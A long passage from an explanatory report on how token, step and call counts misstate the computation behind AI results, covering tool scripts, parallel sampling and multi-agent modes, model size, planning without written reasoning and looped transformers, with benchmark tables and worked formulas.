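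In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tool calls per turn within a single model, GPT-5, which answered 100 BrowseComp questions under several limits on turns. With a limit of 100 turns and one call per turn, it averaged 45.7 turns and got 66% right. With the same limit and three calls per turn, it averaged 23.8 turns and got 68% right. Turns fell by almost half, but tool calls rose from about 45 to about 70. The cost for all 100 questions fell from $102.50 to $65.70.

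With a limit of 10 turns, GPT-5 got 44% right when it made one call per turn and 56% right when it made eight. It used nearly all 10 turns in both cases, so almost identical step counts covered very different amounts of searching.

In *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026), some models needed twice as many steps to do the same amount of work. The 11 models tested had to repair programs that had stopped working after updates to other software. Each model could make up to 100 calls and run the program's tests up to 10 times. Most models could explain their reasoning and request a tool in the same reply. Meta's Llama models couldn't combine the two in that format, so they needed one call to reason and another to use the tool. They could therefore get at most 50 tool results from 100 calls, while the other models could get up to 100.

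Fujii and colleagues knew this might put Llama at a disadvantage, but they counted calls because they considered them a better guide to computation than completed rounds of reasoning and tool use. The effect on the final scores was probably small, since most models improved little after about 50 calls. With a cap of 30 calls, Llama would have had only 15 tool results to work with, and the disadvantage could have been much larger.

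A script can fit even more work into a single step. Zheng and colleagues repeated their benchmark with a tool for running code, and every model's success rate rose. Averaged over 11 models, tool calls per task fell from 60.4 to 15.9 and turns from 14.9 to 9.9, but the tool-call totals with code exclude calls made inside scripts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 went from the most tool calls per task (71.6) to the second fewest (8.8) when it could run code.

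The relationship between call count and success also changed. Without code, models that made more calls tended to succeed more often (r = 0.57), and a low count often meant that a model acted before it had all the information. With code, the correlation was weakly negative (r = −0.36). Zheng and colleagues warn that fewer calls by the model "do not imply less work".

Tool calls and tokens don't always fall by the same proportion, either. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents doing office work, found that calling tools from scripts cut input tokens substantially but the number of tool calls only modestly.

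### Computation outside the model

By the rule of thumb, a model with 40 billion active parameters uses 2 × 40 billion × 300 = 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 300-token script. A processor core that does 10 billion operations a second would do that many operations in 40 minutes, and 100 such cores would do them in 24 seconds. The budget script only adds up a few thousand numbers, so it would run in a tiny fraction of a second. A script that tests millions of possible designs could run for days, though the model might write 300 tokens in either case.

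Most tools run for far less than 40 minutes, but they can still take up much of an agent's time. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) timed several agents on two computer systems. On one of them, a program for summarizing web pages took 48% to 55% of a web agent's total time, depending on the questions, and running code took 25% to 38% of a coding agent's time. The tools' share of the arithmetic was probably much smaller, because the graphics processors that run the model do far more operations per second than ordinary processors.

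A tool can also contain a language model. When GPT-5 opened a web page in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the page and passed on only the relevant information. GPT-5's token count includes that extract but none of the tokens Gemini read to produce it.

ARC Prize describes some of the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness called PRO-LONG. For one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to find routes. It then wrote combat_solver.py for the rules of fighting and patrol_solver.py for the patrols' movements. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

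Such programs can replace a great deal of written reasoning. A standard search for the shortest route through a maze visits each square at most once. At 100 operations per square, searching a maze of 4,096 squares takes at most about 410,000 operations, or 41 microseconds on the processor core above. If a model with 40 billion active parameters wrote just one token about each square, it would use 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 800 million times as many operations. Adding the tools' operations to the model's would therefore account for more of the computation but still measure progress poorly.

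PRO-LONG also keeps a complete log of each game, which the agent can search with code instead of rereading. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that this matched or beat the best earlier results on the public games with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. One agent wrote a program that replayed every logged action to check whether its model of the game predicted the right board each time. Neither the token count nor the benchmark's action count includes the replayed moves.

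Agents can also save working code for later tasks, according to Anthropic's article on MCP. An agent that kept its budget script could repeat the check next quarter without writing the script again. It would use fewer tokens the second time, even though the task and the model were the same.

### Whether to count it

A running script arguably isn't the model's effort, just as a spreadsheet's arithmetic isn't the accountant's. Whether to count the script's work depends on whether the count is meant to measure the model or the whole system.

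A token or step count meant to measure the model should leave out the script's computation. But the tools still affect how much the model has to read and write, as Rai's results show, so a fair comparison has to give every model the same tools. Even then, a low count may reflect skill at handing work to code more than concise reasoning, and that skill won't help on a task where the model can't run code.

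A count meant to measure the whole system should include the computation done by the tools and by any other models they use. ARC Prize treats Astra's results in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no way to run code. A token cap limits only the model's share of what an agent can do. Limiting the rest requires caps on how long scripts can run, how many processors they can use and how often they can call other models.

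## Parallel sampling: from o3's repeated attempts to GPT-5.6 ultra

In parallel sampling, a harness runs a model several times on the same problem and produces one answer from the results. The token total can then include many attempts that contributed nothing to the answer.

### Votes, checkers and shared work

In the simplest form of parallel sampling, the model makes several independent attempts and the harness returns the most common answer. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* lists this voting among the main techniques behind the reasoning systems of 2025. The harness can instead use a checker, such as software tests, a proof checker or a second model that grades answers, to pick one of the attempts. Agents can also divide a task, with one agent combining the results.

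For independent attempts, suppose each one succeeds with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.2, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 59% for four attempts and 97% for 16. But the user wants one answer, so the harness has to choose among the attempts. The table shows how often it returns a right answer under different methods of choosing, with ties broken at random.

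| Method of choosing (p = 0.2) | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 20% | 59% | 97% |
| Vote, when every wrong answer is different | 20% | 28% | 87% |
| Vote, when every wrong answer is the same | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Sixteen attempts use about the same number of tokens in every row. Voting works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, so it can succeed even when most attempts fail. But if the model tends to give one wrong answer more often than the right one, more votes make the result worse. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, and two correct programs are rarely identical.

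An imperfect checker limits how accurate repeated sampling can be. If a model is right on 20% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or 71%, however many attempts the model makes.

In the formula, p must also be the chance of success on one particular problem. A model that always solves a fifth of a test's questions and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but its score stays at 20% with 16 attempts.

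### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark made of grid puzzles that don't involve a series of moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI asked for two settings, one with 6 samples (attempts) per task and one with 1,024. These are the results on 100 private tasks:

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
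|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | 55,800 | 55,700 |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

The average sample was the same length in both settings, so the extra tokens came from more attempts rather than longer reasoning. Tokens rose 170-fold but time only about 11-fold, which suggests that many of the samples ran at once.

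If every task had the same chance p of being solved in one attempt and the checker were perfect, a score of 75.7% with 6 attempts would mean a p of about 0.21. At least one of 1,024 attempts at each task would then almost certainly succeed, yet o3 missed 12.5% of the tasks with that many attempts. Either some tasks were far harder for o3 than others, or it sometimes found the right answer and failed to select it.

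Outsiders don't know how o3 made that selection. In 2024, ARC Prize guessed that a second model guided a search through possible lines of reasoning. Six months later, it used o3's sample setting as its example of parallel attempts combined by vote or consensus.

OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, so its scores don't measure the effect of sampling alone. The version of o3 released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize found that it scored 53% at medium effort and later 60.8% at high effort, which cost $0.50 per task.

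### One long chain or several short ones

Suppose a model writes either one 80,000-token chain of reasoning or four 20,000-token chains in parallel. The total is the same, but at 80 tokens a second per chain, the single chain takes about 17 minutes and the parallel chains take about four minutes.

The long chain works better for problems where each step depends on the last. If a proof takes 50,000 tokens to work out, none of the short chains can finish it. But if the model can solve a problem in 15,000 tokens once it picks the right approach, the short chains work better, because each one is another chance to pick it.

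Attention also makes the single chain take more computation. By the formula given earlier, a model shaped like Llama-2-70B would use about 1.5 times as much computation on the single chain as on the four short ones combined, leaving out the prompt.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares one long run with ten independent runs that each get a tenth of its token budget. It covers six OpenAI and Anthropic models. The full budget is 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and includes input, output and reasoning tokens.

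| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs start to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

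The ten-run column counts a success if any of the ten runs succeeds, so it assumes a checker that can always identify a successful run. A real system would gain less from repeated runs, especially on medical questions, where no simple test identifies the best answer. HealthBench normally gives partial credit, but for this comparison McFadyen and colleagues counted any answer above the median score as a success.

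Ten runs helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks without tools. On the other three, where a model has to run code and build on the results, splitting the budget helped only when each run still had between about half a million and 3 million tokens.

Splitting a token budget across several runs also changes how many steps it covers, because every call rereads the history and histories stay shorter in short runs. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and, as in this study, the harness summarizes the history when it reaches 130,000 tokens. Ignoring the length of the summaries, one run of 10 million tokens covers roughly 170 steps, while ten runs of 1 million tokens cover about 310 in total, nearly twice as many.

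Splitting a fixed budget into ten runs can help an older model but hurt a newer one. Newer models gained less from the split on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one. The FrontierMath evidence is thin because the study used only 12 problems from it.

### Larger budgets and repeated submissions

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much scores improve when models get more tokens than the usual budgets allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget for a single run from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. The gains were only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where published tests already allow many millions of tokens. HealthBench scores also rose by only about 0.3 points, although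 the budget increased from 16,000 tokens to 10 million.

The effect of a cap also depended on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A low cap would have hidden part of the difference between the older and later models.

Within each run, a model could submit up to 999 answers, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Counting all submissions instead of only the first raised scores by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). The harness reported whether each answer was correct in half of the runs and only confirmed that the answer was saved in the other half. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it.

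The feedback works like a perfect checker inside the run, since the model can keep trying until the feedback confirms a correct answer. Even the 9.3 points depend on outside help, because the scoring picked out the right answer afterwards. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

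Many runs ended before using their budget of several million tokens, because a second model stopped any run that gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98.1% of runs ended this way and 1.9% ran out of tokens. The cap mattered much more on TerminalBench, where 34.5% ran out.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. This is a clear improvement on using a single cap, but matching raw token counts doesn't correct for different tokenizers.

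### Four agents in GPT-5.6 ultra

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with a setting called ultra, which runs four agents at once by default. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) explains that a primary agent assigns subtasks to subagents, which work in parallel, and then combines their results. Because the agents divide the work, the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Gpt-5.6*, compares the flagship model, Sol, with and without ultra:

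| Benchmark | Sol, one agent | Sol Ultra, four agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The gains are 2 to 3 points. According to the announcement, ultra uses more tokens to get better and faster results, but the amounts appear only in charts. For BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro, the charts also include runs with 16 agents. The output token and cost figures cover all the agents, while the time figures cover only the primary agent. OpenAI estimates the times by simulation, so actual times may differ.

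Four agents don't necessarily use four times as many tokens as one. In the earlier example of 60 lookups of 1,000 tokens each, a single agent that makes one lookup per call takes in 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 1.83 million input tokens. If three subagents make 20 lookups each, they take in 3 × 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 630,000 in total. But the split adds other tokens, because each subagent has to read its own instructions, and the primary agent has to write those instructions and read the reports. Subagents may also repeat each other's work.

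OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a feature that developers can use to build similar systems. By default, up to three subagents can work at the same time as the primary agent. But that setting doesn't limit the total number of subagents in a run, and subagents can create others. A run with at most four agents working at once could therefore use 20 in total. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before.

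Step counts become ambiguous too. If the primary agent makes 5 model calls and three subagents make 20 each, the total is 65 calls, but the longest sequence of calls that had to wait for one another may be only 25. A 50-step limit would stop this run if it counted every call, but not if it counted only the longest sequence. Developers can't use OpenAI's usual cap on tool calls instead, because it doesn't work in this mode.

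### What users learn about "pro" and "deep think" products

Companies also sell parallel work as a single premium model or setting, and the token count then depends on the product.

| Product | Description | Tokens the user pays for |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | More compute to "think harder" | Coverage unclear, at a higher price per token |
| Pro mode in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 | More model work, one final answer | All work behind the answer, at the standard price |
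| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Several agents at once | None, since users pay by the month |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that the pro version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT is the ordinary reasoning model with parallel computation added, and it lists o3-pro as that version's predecessor. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests in the parallel setting because it considered the ordinary model's results a good guide to the parallel setting's. That assumption may be reasonable for a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the gains McFadyen and colleagues measured suggest it is riskier for tests of capability.

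For the older pro models, the extra computation seems to appear more in the price per token than in the token count. OpenAI's *o3-pro* lists $20 per million input tokens, against $2 for o3. In ARC Prize's tests on ARC-AGI-1, o3-pro cost about eight times as much per task as o3 ($4.16 against $0.50) and scored nearly the same. If o3-pro's output tokens were also ten times the price, it was billed for slightly fewer tokens than o3, even though it did more work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* lists $180 per million output tokens, six times the $30 that OckBench's costs imply for GPT-5.5.

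The newer pro mode includes the extra work in the token count. OpenAI says it adds up the model work that went into the final answer and bills it at the model's standard rates. This suggests that discarded attempts count, but a user who sees 100,000 tokens can't tell whether they came from one long chain or ten short ones. Totals from GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 in pro mode aren't comparable, despite the shared name.

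Google's Deep Think gives users less information about token use. TechTarget describes the Gemini 2.5 version as a system of several agents that work simultaneously, available through a subscription at $249.99 a month. Because the fee is flat, users can't tell from it how many tokens an individual answer took.

Developers who use OpenAI's hosted agents can see usage for the primary agent and each subagent separately. But OpenAI's *Observability and usage* warns that these records are not a final bill, can change later and may be missing in some cases. A missing record doesn't mean the agent used no tokens, so adding up the available records can understate the total.

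## Model size: Inkling and Inkling-Small write the same amount with different computation

Even a complete and accurate token count leaves out the size of the model that wrote the tokens. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released two models that write about the same amount and get about the same results. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) lists 41 billion active parameters for the larger model, Inkling, and 12 billion for Inkling-Small, which the company trained with a similar recipe. Artificial Analysis measured the scores and token counts below. The last row estimates computation with the rule of thumb, 2 × active parameters × tokens.

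| | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 975 billion | 276 billion |
| Active parameters | 41 billion | 12 billion |
| Intelligence Index score | 41 | 40 |
| Output tokens per task | about 25,000 | about 24,000 |
| FLOP to write the output | 2.05 × 10¹⁵ | 0.58 × 10¹⁵ |

Inkling does about 3.6 times as much computation as Inkling-Small to write its output, although the two models write about the same number of tokens. The computation ratio is 3.3 when calculated from the token totals for the whole index, which are 128 million for Inkling and 131 million for Inkling-Small.

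Despite the extra computation, Inkling scores only one point higher than Inkling-Small overall, and it scores lower on several individual tests. Inkling-Small is ahead on Humanity's Last Exam (32% against 30%) and GPQA Diamond (89% against 87%), and the two tie at 55% on Terminal-Bench. Inkling is clearly better on the agent benchmark τ³-Banking (24% against 15%) and on factual questions (40% against 31%).

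Comparing Inkling with Inkling-Small doesn't isolate the effect of size. Inkling-Small came out two weeks later, and its training recipe was similar but not identical, so better training may have made up for some of the missing parameters. But more computation per token doesn't guarantee a better result. GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active parameters, does almost the same computation per token as Inkling and scores 51.

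These figures cover only output. On a test of long office tasks, Inkling took an average of 81 turns and Inkling-Small took 34. Inkling therefore probably processed more input as well, which would widen the gap in total computation on that test.

### Which parameters work on each token

Both models are mixture-of-experts models, like Mixtral in the earlier example. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A dense model runs every token through all of that network. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones, and the layer combines their outputs.

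According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, Inkling has 66 layers, and each layer after the first two has 256 experts that a router chooses from and two more that process every token. The router picks six for each token, so a token uses 8 of the 258 experts in a layer, or about 3%. Every token also uses the attention parts and the first two layers, which raises the share of the model's parameters that are active to 4.2%. The router may pick different experts for the next token, so a long output can use most of the 975 billion parameters, although each token uses only 41 billion.

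Active parameters determine the amount of arithmetic per token, while total parameters determine how much memory the model needs and affect how many facts it can store. At two bytes per parameter, Inkling needs almost 2 terabytes of memory and Inkling-Small about 0.55. Artificial Analysis notes that low accuracy on factual questions, Inkling-Small's main weakness, is typical of models with fewer total parameters.

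One model can write more tokens than another and still do less computation. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), a DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model wrote a great many tokens but used less computation than Meta's dense Llama 405B. A model with 40 billion active parameters can write about ten tokens with the computation Llama 405B needs to write one. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, wrote 80% more tokens per task than Inkling but used about 43% less computation.

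The rule of thumb leaves out attention, which matters more in these models because using fewer experts doesn't reduce it. It also leaves out the time a processor spends fetching stored results for all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, put both costs on one scale:

equivalent FLOP = arithmetic + I × memory traffic

where I is the number of operations the hardware can do in the time it takes to fetch one stored number. By this measure, once an output passed 4,096 tokens, attention cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the work done with the parameters.

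Small models save less memory on stored results than their size suggests. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes to store its results for 32,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B, with about 53 times as many parameters, needs only 8 gigabytes. Inkling may therefore cost less than 3.6 times as much to run as Inkling-Small.

Inkling limits the arithmetic for attention by restricting attention to the previous 512 tokens in 55 of its 66 layers. If its attention is as wide as the rest of the network, the earlier formula implies that attention adds only about 5% to the arithmetic for a 25,000-token output after a short prompt.

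### When the company keeps the size secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders can't convert those models' tokens into FLOP. When Du and colleagues plotted OckBench results by model size, they gave closed models in the same tier the same assumed size, so Claude Opus and Gemini Pro share one value. For open mixture-of-experts models, they used the square root of total × active parameters, which would give about 200 billion for Inkling. These sizes are good enough for a chart, but they can't show a difference in computation between Opus and Gemini Pro, because both models were assigned the same size.

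The missing sizes could change which model appears to have used more computation. In the Artificial Analysis results described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra used 27,000. By the rule of thumb, Fable would have used slightly less computation per task than Astra if it had a third as many active parameters, and almost nine times as much if it had three times as many.

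### Planning without writing

A larger model might save tokens by doing more of the work inside each forward pass. Each pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another before the model produces a token. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps models can plan without writing anything before the answer. Their puzzle is a star-shaped network of numbered points, with several branches of equal length. Suppose the centre is 7 and the branches are 7–2–9–4 and 7–5–1–8. The model sees the six connections in random order and must immediately name the first point on the way from 7 to 4. Nothing near the centre distinguishes 2 from 5, so the model has to trace the branch back from 4 to 9 to 2 to 7, which takes three steps.

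With k branches, a model that guesses among the centre's neighbours is right 1/k of the time, so Xu and colleagues converted accuracy to

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They trained most of the models on puzzles of a single depth, with feedback only on the final answer, and recorded the greatest depth at which each model did detectably better than chance.

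| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 1.6 million | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | Extra training | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Extra training | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Extra training | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | Extra training | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Extra training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

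Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but managed only two more steps. OpenAI doesn't offer extra training for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues treat its seven steps as a minimum.

The main obstacle seems to be learning the method rather than running it. The small transformer still couldn't get past three steps when it had 16 or 32 layers instead of 8. Larger models trained on six-step puzzles never beat guessing, yet some trained on five-step puzzles could then solve puzzles of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps in one pass because their training included easy puzzles as well as hard ones. When models learned to write the steps out, they solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

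The greatest depth hides a large difference in reliability, because a model needs to beat chance on only one number of branches to get credit for a depth. These are average skills over five numbers of branches, with no extra training and no examples in the prompt:

| Model | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
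| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

GPT-5.4 was far more dependable than the others on short plans, although its size may not be the reason, since its training also differs.

Even across the full range, planning seven steps at a time instead of three would save only a modest number of tokens. In the ideal case, the model would write three results instead of seven to get through a 20-step puzzle. Nobody tested this, and the puzzle is deliberately artificial, with none of the hints that real problems often contain.

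Models get mixed results on questions that require linking facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) told models three people's birth years and which other people were born in the same years, then asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, couldn't reliably beat the one-in-three guessing rate.

Newer models do much better. In September 2026, Subramani tested two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, allowing no reasoning tokens. GPT-6 Astra could often link four or five facts, and GPT-5.6 Sol two or three. One prompt started from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The models had to count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra got it right every time and Sol 30% of the time. But Astra runs some layers more than once per token, so its advantage may have little to do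 with size.

Some problems seem to need written reasoning even from very capable models. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks such as finding which of two symbols is more common in a list. With little or no reasoning, both models' accuracy fell to chance as the lists got longer. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect, but its token count grew in proportion to the list's length, the minimum growth the paper's theory predicts. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number, the models did well without reasoning, and longer lists didn't make them write more.

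### A small model with more attempts

A smaller model can also make up for its size by writing more. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on high-school competition maths. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers and a checker to judge each step of a solution. They then gave this model extra attempts and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once.

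The two models had equal FLOP budgets, including training. Let X be the computation for training the smaller model and Y the computation it would use to answer every question once. A model M times larger needs M(X + Y). If the smaller model gets the same total, it can spend M(X + Y) − X on answering, so

extra allowance = M + (M − 1) × X/Y

times its normal amount. With M = 14, the smaller model gets 27 times its normal amount if training and answering cost the same. It gets 144 times if training costs ten times as much as answering, but only about 15 times if answering costs ten times as much as training. What counts as an equal budget therefore depends on how heavily people will use the model.

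The smaller model did better on easy and intermediate questions, and on some hard ones when answering was a small part of the total computation. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, where extra attempts hardly helped, and on more of the hard questions as answering took up a larger share of the total. This fits the formula for repeated attempts, in which a near-zero chance of success on each attempt means that the chance of at least one success stays low even after many attempts.

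Later work supports the result for some tasks. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using the right search method, beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 maths problems. The best method depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, also found that no method was always best, after studying more than 30 billion tokens written by eight models.

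Sadhukhan and colleagues argue that studies like Snell's overestimate the efficiency of small models by counting only arithmetic. When they also counted the work of fetching stored results, they found that running Qwen3 models with fewer than 14 billion parameters for longer was rarely a better use of computation than switching to a larger model. In another model family, the threshold was 7 billion.

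In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared model size with written reasoning more directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, either to answer directly or to reason first. The same larger model supplied both kinds of training examples. On open-ended maths, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55.4%, and a 14-billion-parameter model that answered directly scored 53.6%. If the reasoning made the output seven times as long, the 3-billion-parameter model did about 1.5 times as much computation as the 14-billion-parameter one (3 × 7 = 21 against 14).

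In most comparisons at equal computation, a larger model that answered directly did as well as or better than a smaller model that reasoned first. Reasoning was worth the extra computation mainly on open-ended tasks, in models with at least 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, it made outputs 10 to 15 times longer and was usually a poor use of computation.

### When a larger model writes less

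Larger reasoning models often write less because they get fewer answers wrong. In the experiments by Boizard and colleagues, wrong answers were about twice as long as right ones in the smallest model and 1.5 times as long in the largest. Suppose a right answer takes 1,000 tokens in both models. If the small model is right 25% of the time, it averages 1,750 tokens, and if the large one is right 75% of the time, it averages 1,125. The large model's average is 36% lower, even though its right answers are the same length.

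A larger model can write so many fewer tokens that it uses less computation in total, even though each token takes more. In the OckBench results described earlier, Qwen3.5-397B wrote less than a quarter as many tokens as the 9-billion-parameter model in its family and was far more accurate. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters, so by the rule of thumb the smaller model did more than twice as much computation per question.

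In other cases, the larger model writes less but still does more computation. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives averages over four maths benchmarks. The last column applies the rule of thumb, with the smallest model set to 1.

| Model | Output tokens | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B | 8,723 | 43.8% | 1 |
| Qwen-4B | 6,155 | 65.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 3,573 | 71.8% | 2.7 |

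Increasing model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters cut the token count by 29%. The two 4-billion-parameter models were trained differently, and one wrote 42% fewer tokens than the other.

The evidence that larger models use fewer tokens is therefore strongest when the smaller model often fails and writes long outputs when it does. Inkling and Inkling-Small succeed about equally often and use almost the same number of tokens. For closed models, whose size and training are both secret, a short output is weak evidence that the model is large.

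## Repeated layers: Inkling 2 Mini and GPT-6 Astra

Even when a company publishes its model's active parameter count, as Thinking Machines does for Inkling, the rule of thumb works only if each active parameter is used once per token. A looped transformer runs some layers several times on every token with the same weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a small looped transformer that Thinking Machines released in November 2026.

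### Three passes through the middle layers

In an ordinary transformer, each layer takes in a list of numbers that represents the token, changes the numbers and passes them to the next layer. A looped transformer sends the output of a later layer back into an earlier one, so the same weights process it again. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each token goes once through the first six of Inkling 2 Mini's 24 layers, three times through the next 12 and once through the last six. That makes 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layer passes. The model still produces one token, and the usage record looks the same as it would after 24 passes.

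For a looped model, the rule of thumb becomes

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (weights that run once + passes × weights in the loop)

Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active for any one token. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that each extra pass through the repeated layers adds about a billion to the effective number of active parameters. About 1 billion of the active parameters are therefore in the repeated layers, and the other 2.4 billion are used once per token. With three passes, the effective number is 2.4 + 3 × 1 = 5.4 billion, or 10.8 billion FLOP per token. Counting each parameter once would give only 6.8 billion FLOP.

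Sources give different figures for Inkling 2 Mini's "active parameters". Thinking Machines gives 3.4 billion in its text and 5.4 billion in its table of results. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives 3 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) lists 5.4 billion active parameters but 3.1 billion "unique weights" per text token, a count that may leave out weights needed only for images. The 5.4 billion figure is the right one for estimating computation.

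The loops increase the arithmetic done with weights by 59%, but they double the arithmetic for attention, which depends on the number of layer passes. In the attention formula given earlier, L would be 48 for this model, not 24.

Loops can also slow the model down. When one person runs a model on a laptop, the main limit on speed is often how fast the machine can read the weights from memory. Thinking Machines estimates top speeds for memory that delivers 614 gigabytes a second, counting every repeated read. At two bytes per weight, reading 5.4 billion weights per token takes 10.8 gigabytes, which allows at most about 57 tokens a second. If the machine read each weight only once, the limit would be about 90.

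### More tokens than Qwen, less computation

Artificial Analysis compared Inkling 2 Mini with Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model of almost the same total size. The FLOP row shows the rule-of-thumb estimate for the output tokens.

| | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 20 | 20 |
| Total parameters | 26.4 billion | 27 billion |
| Active parameters, counting repeats | 5.4 billion | 27 billion |
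| Output tokens per task | about 152,000 | about 110,000 |
| FLOP to write the output | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Cost per task | $0.59 | $3.53 |
| Time per task | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |

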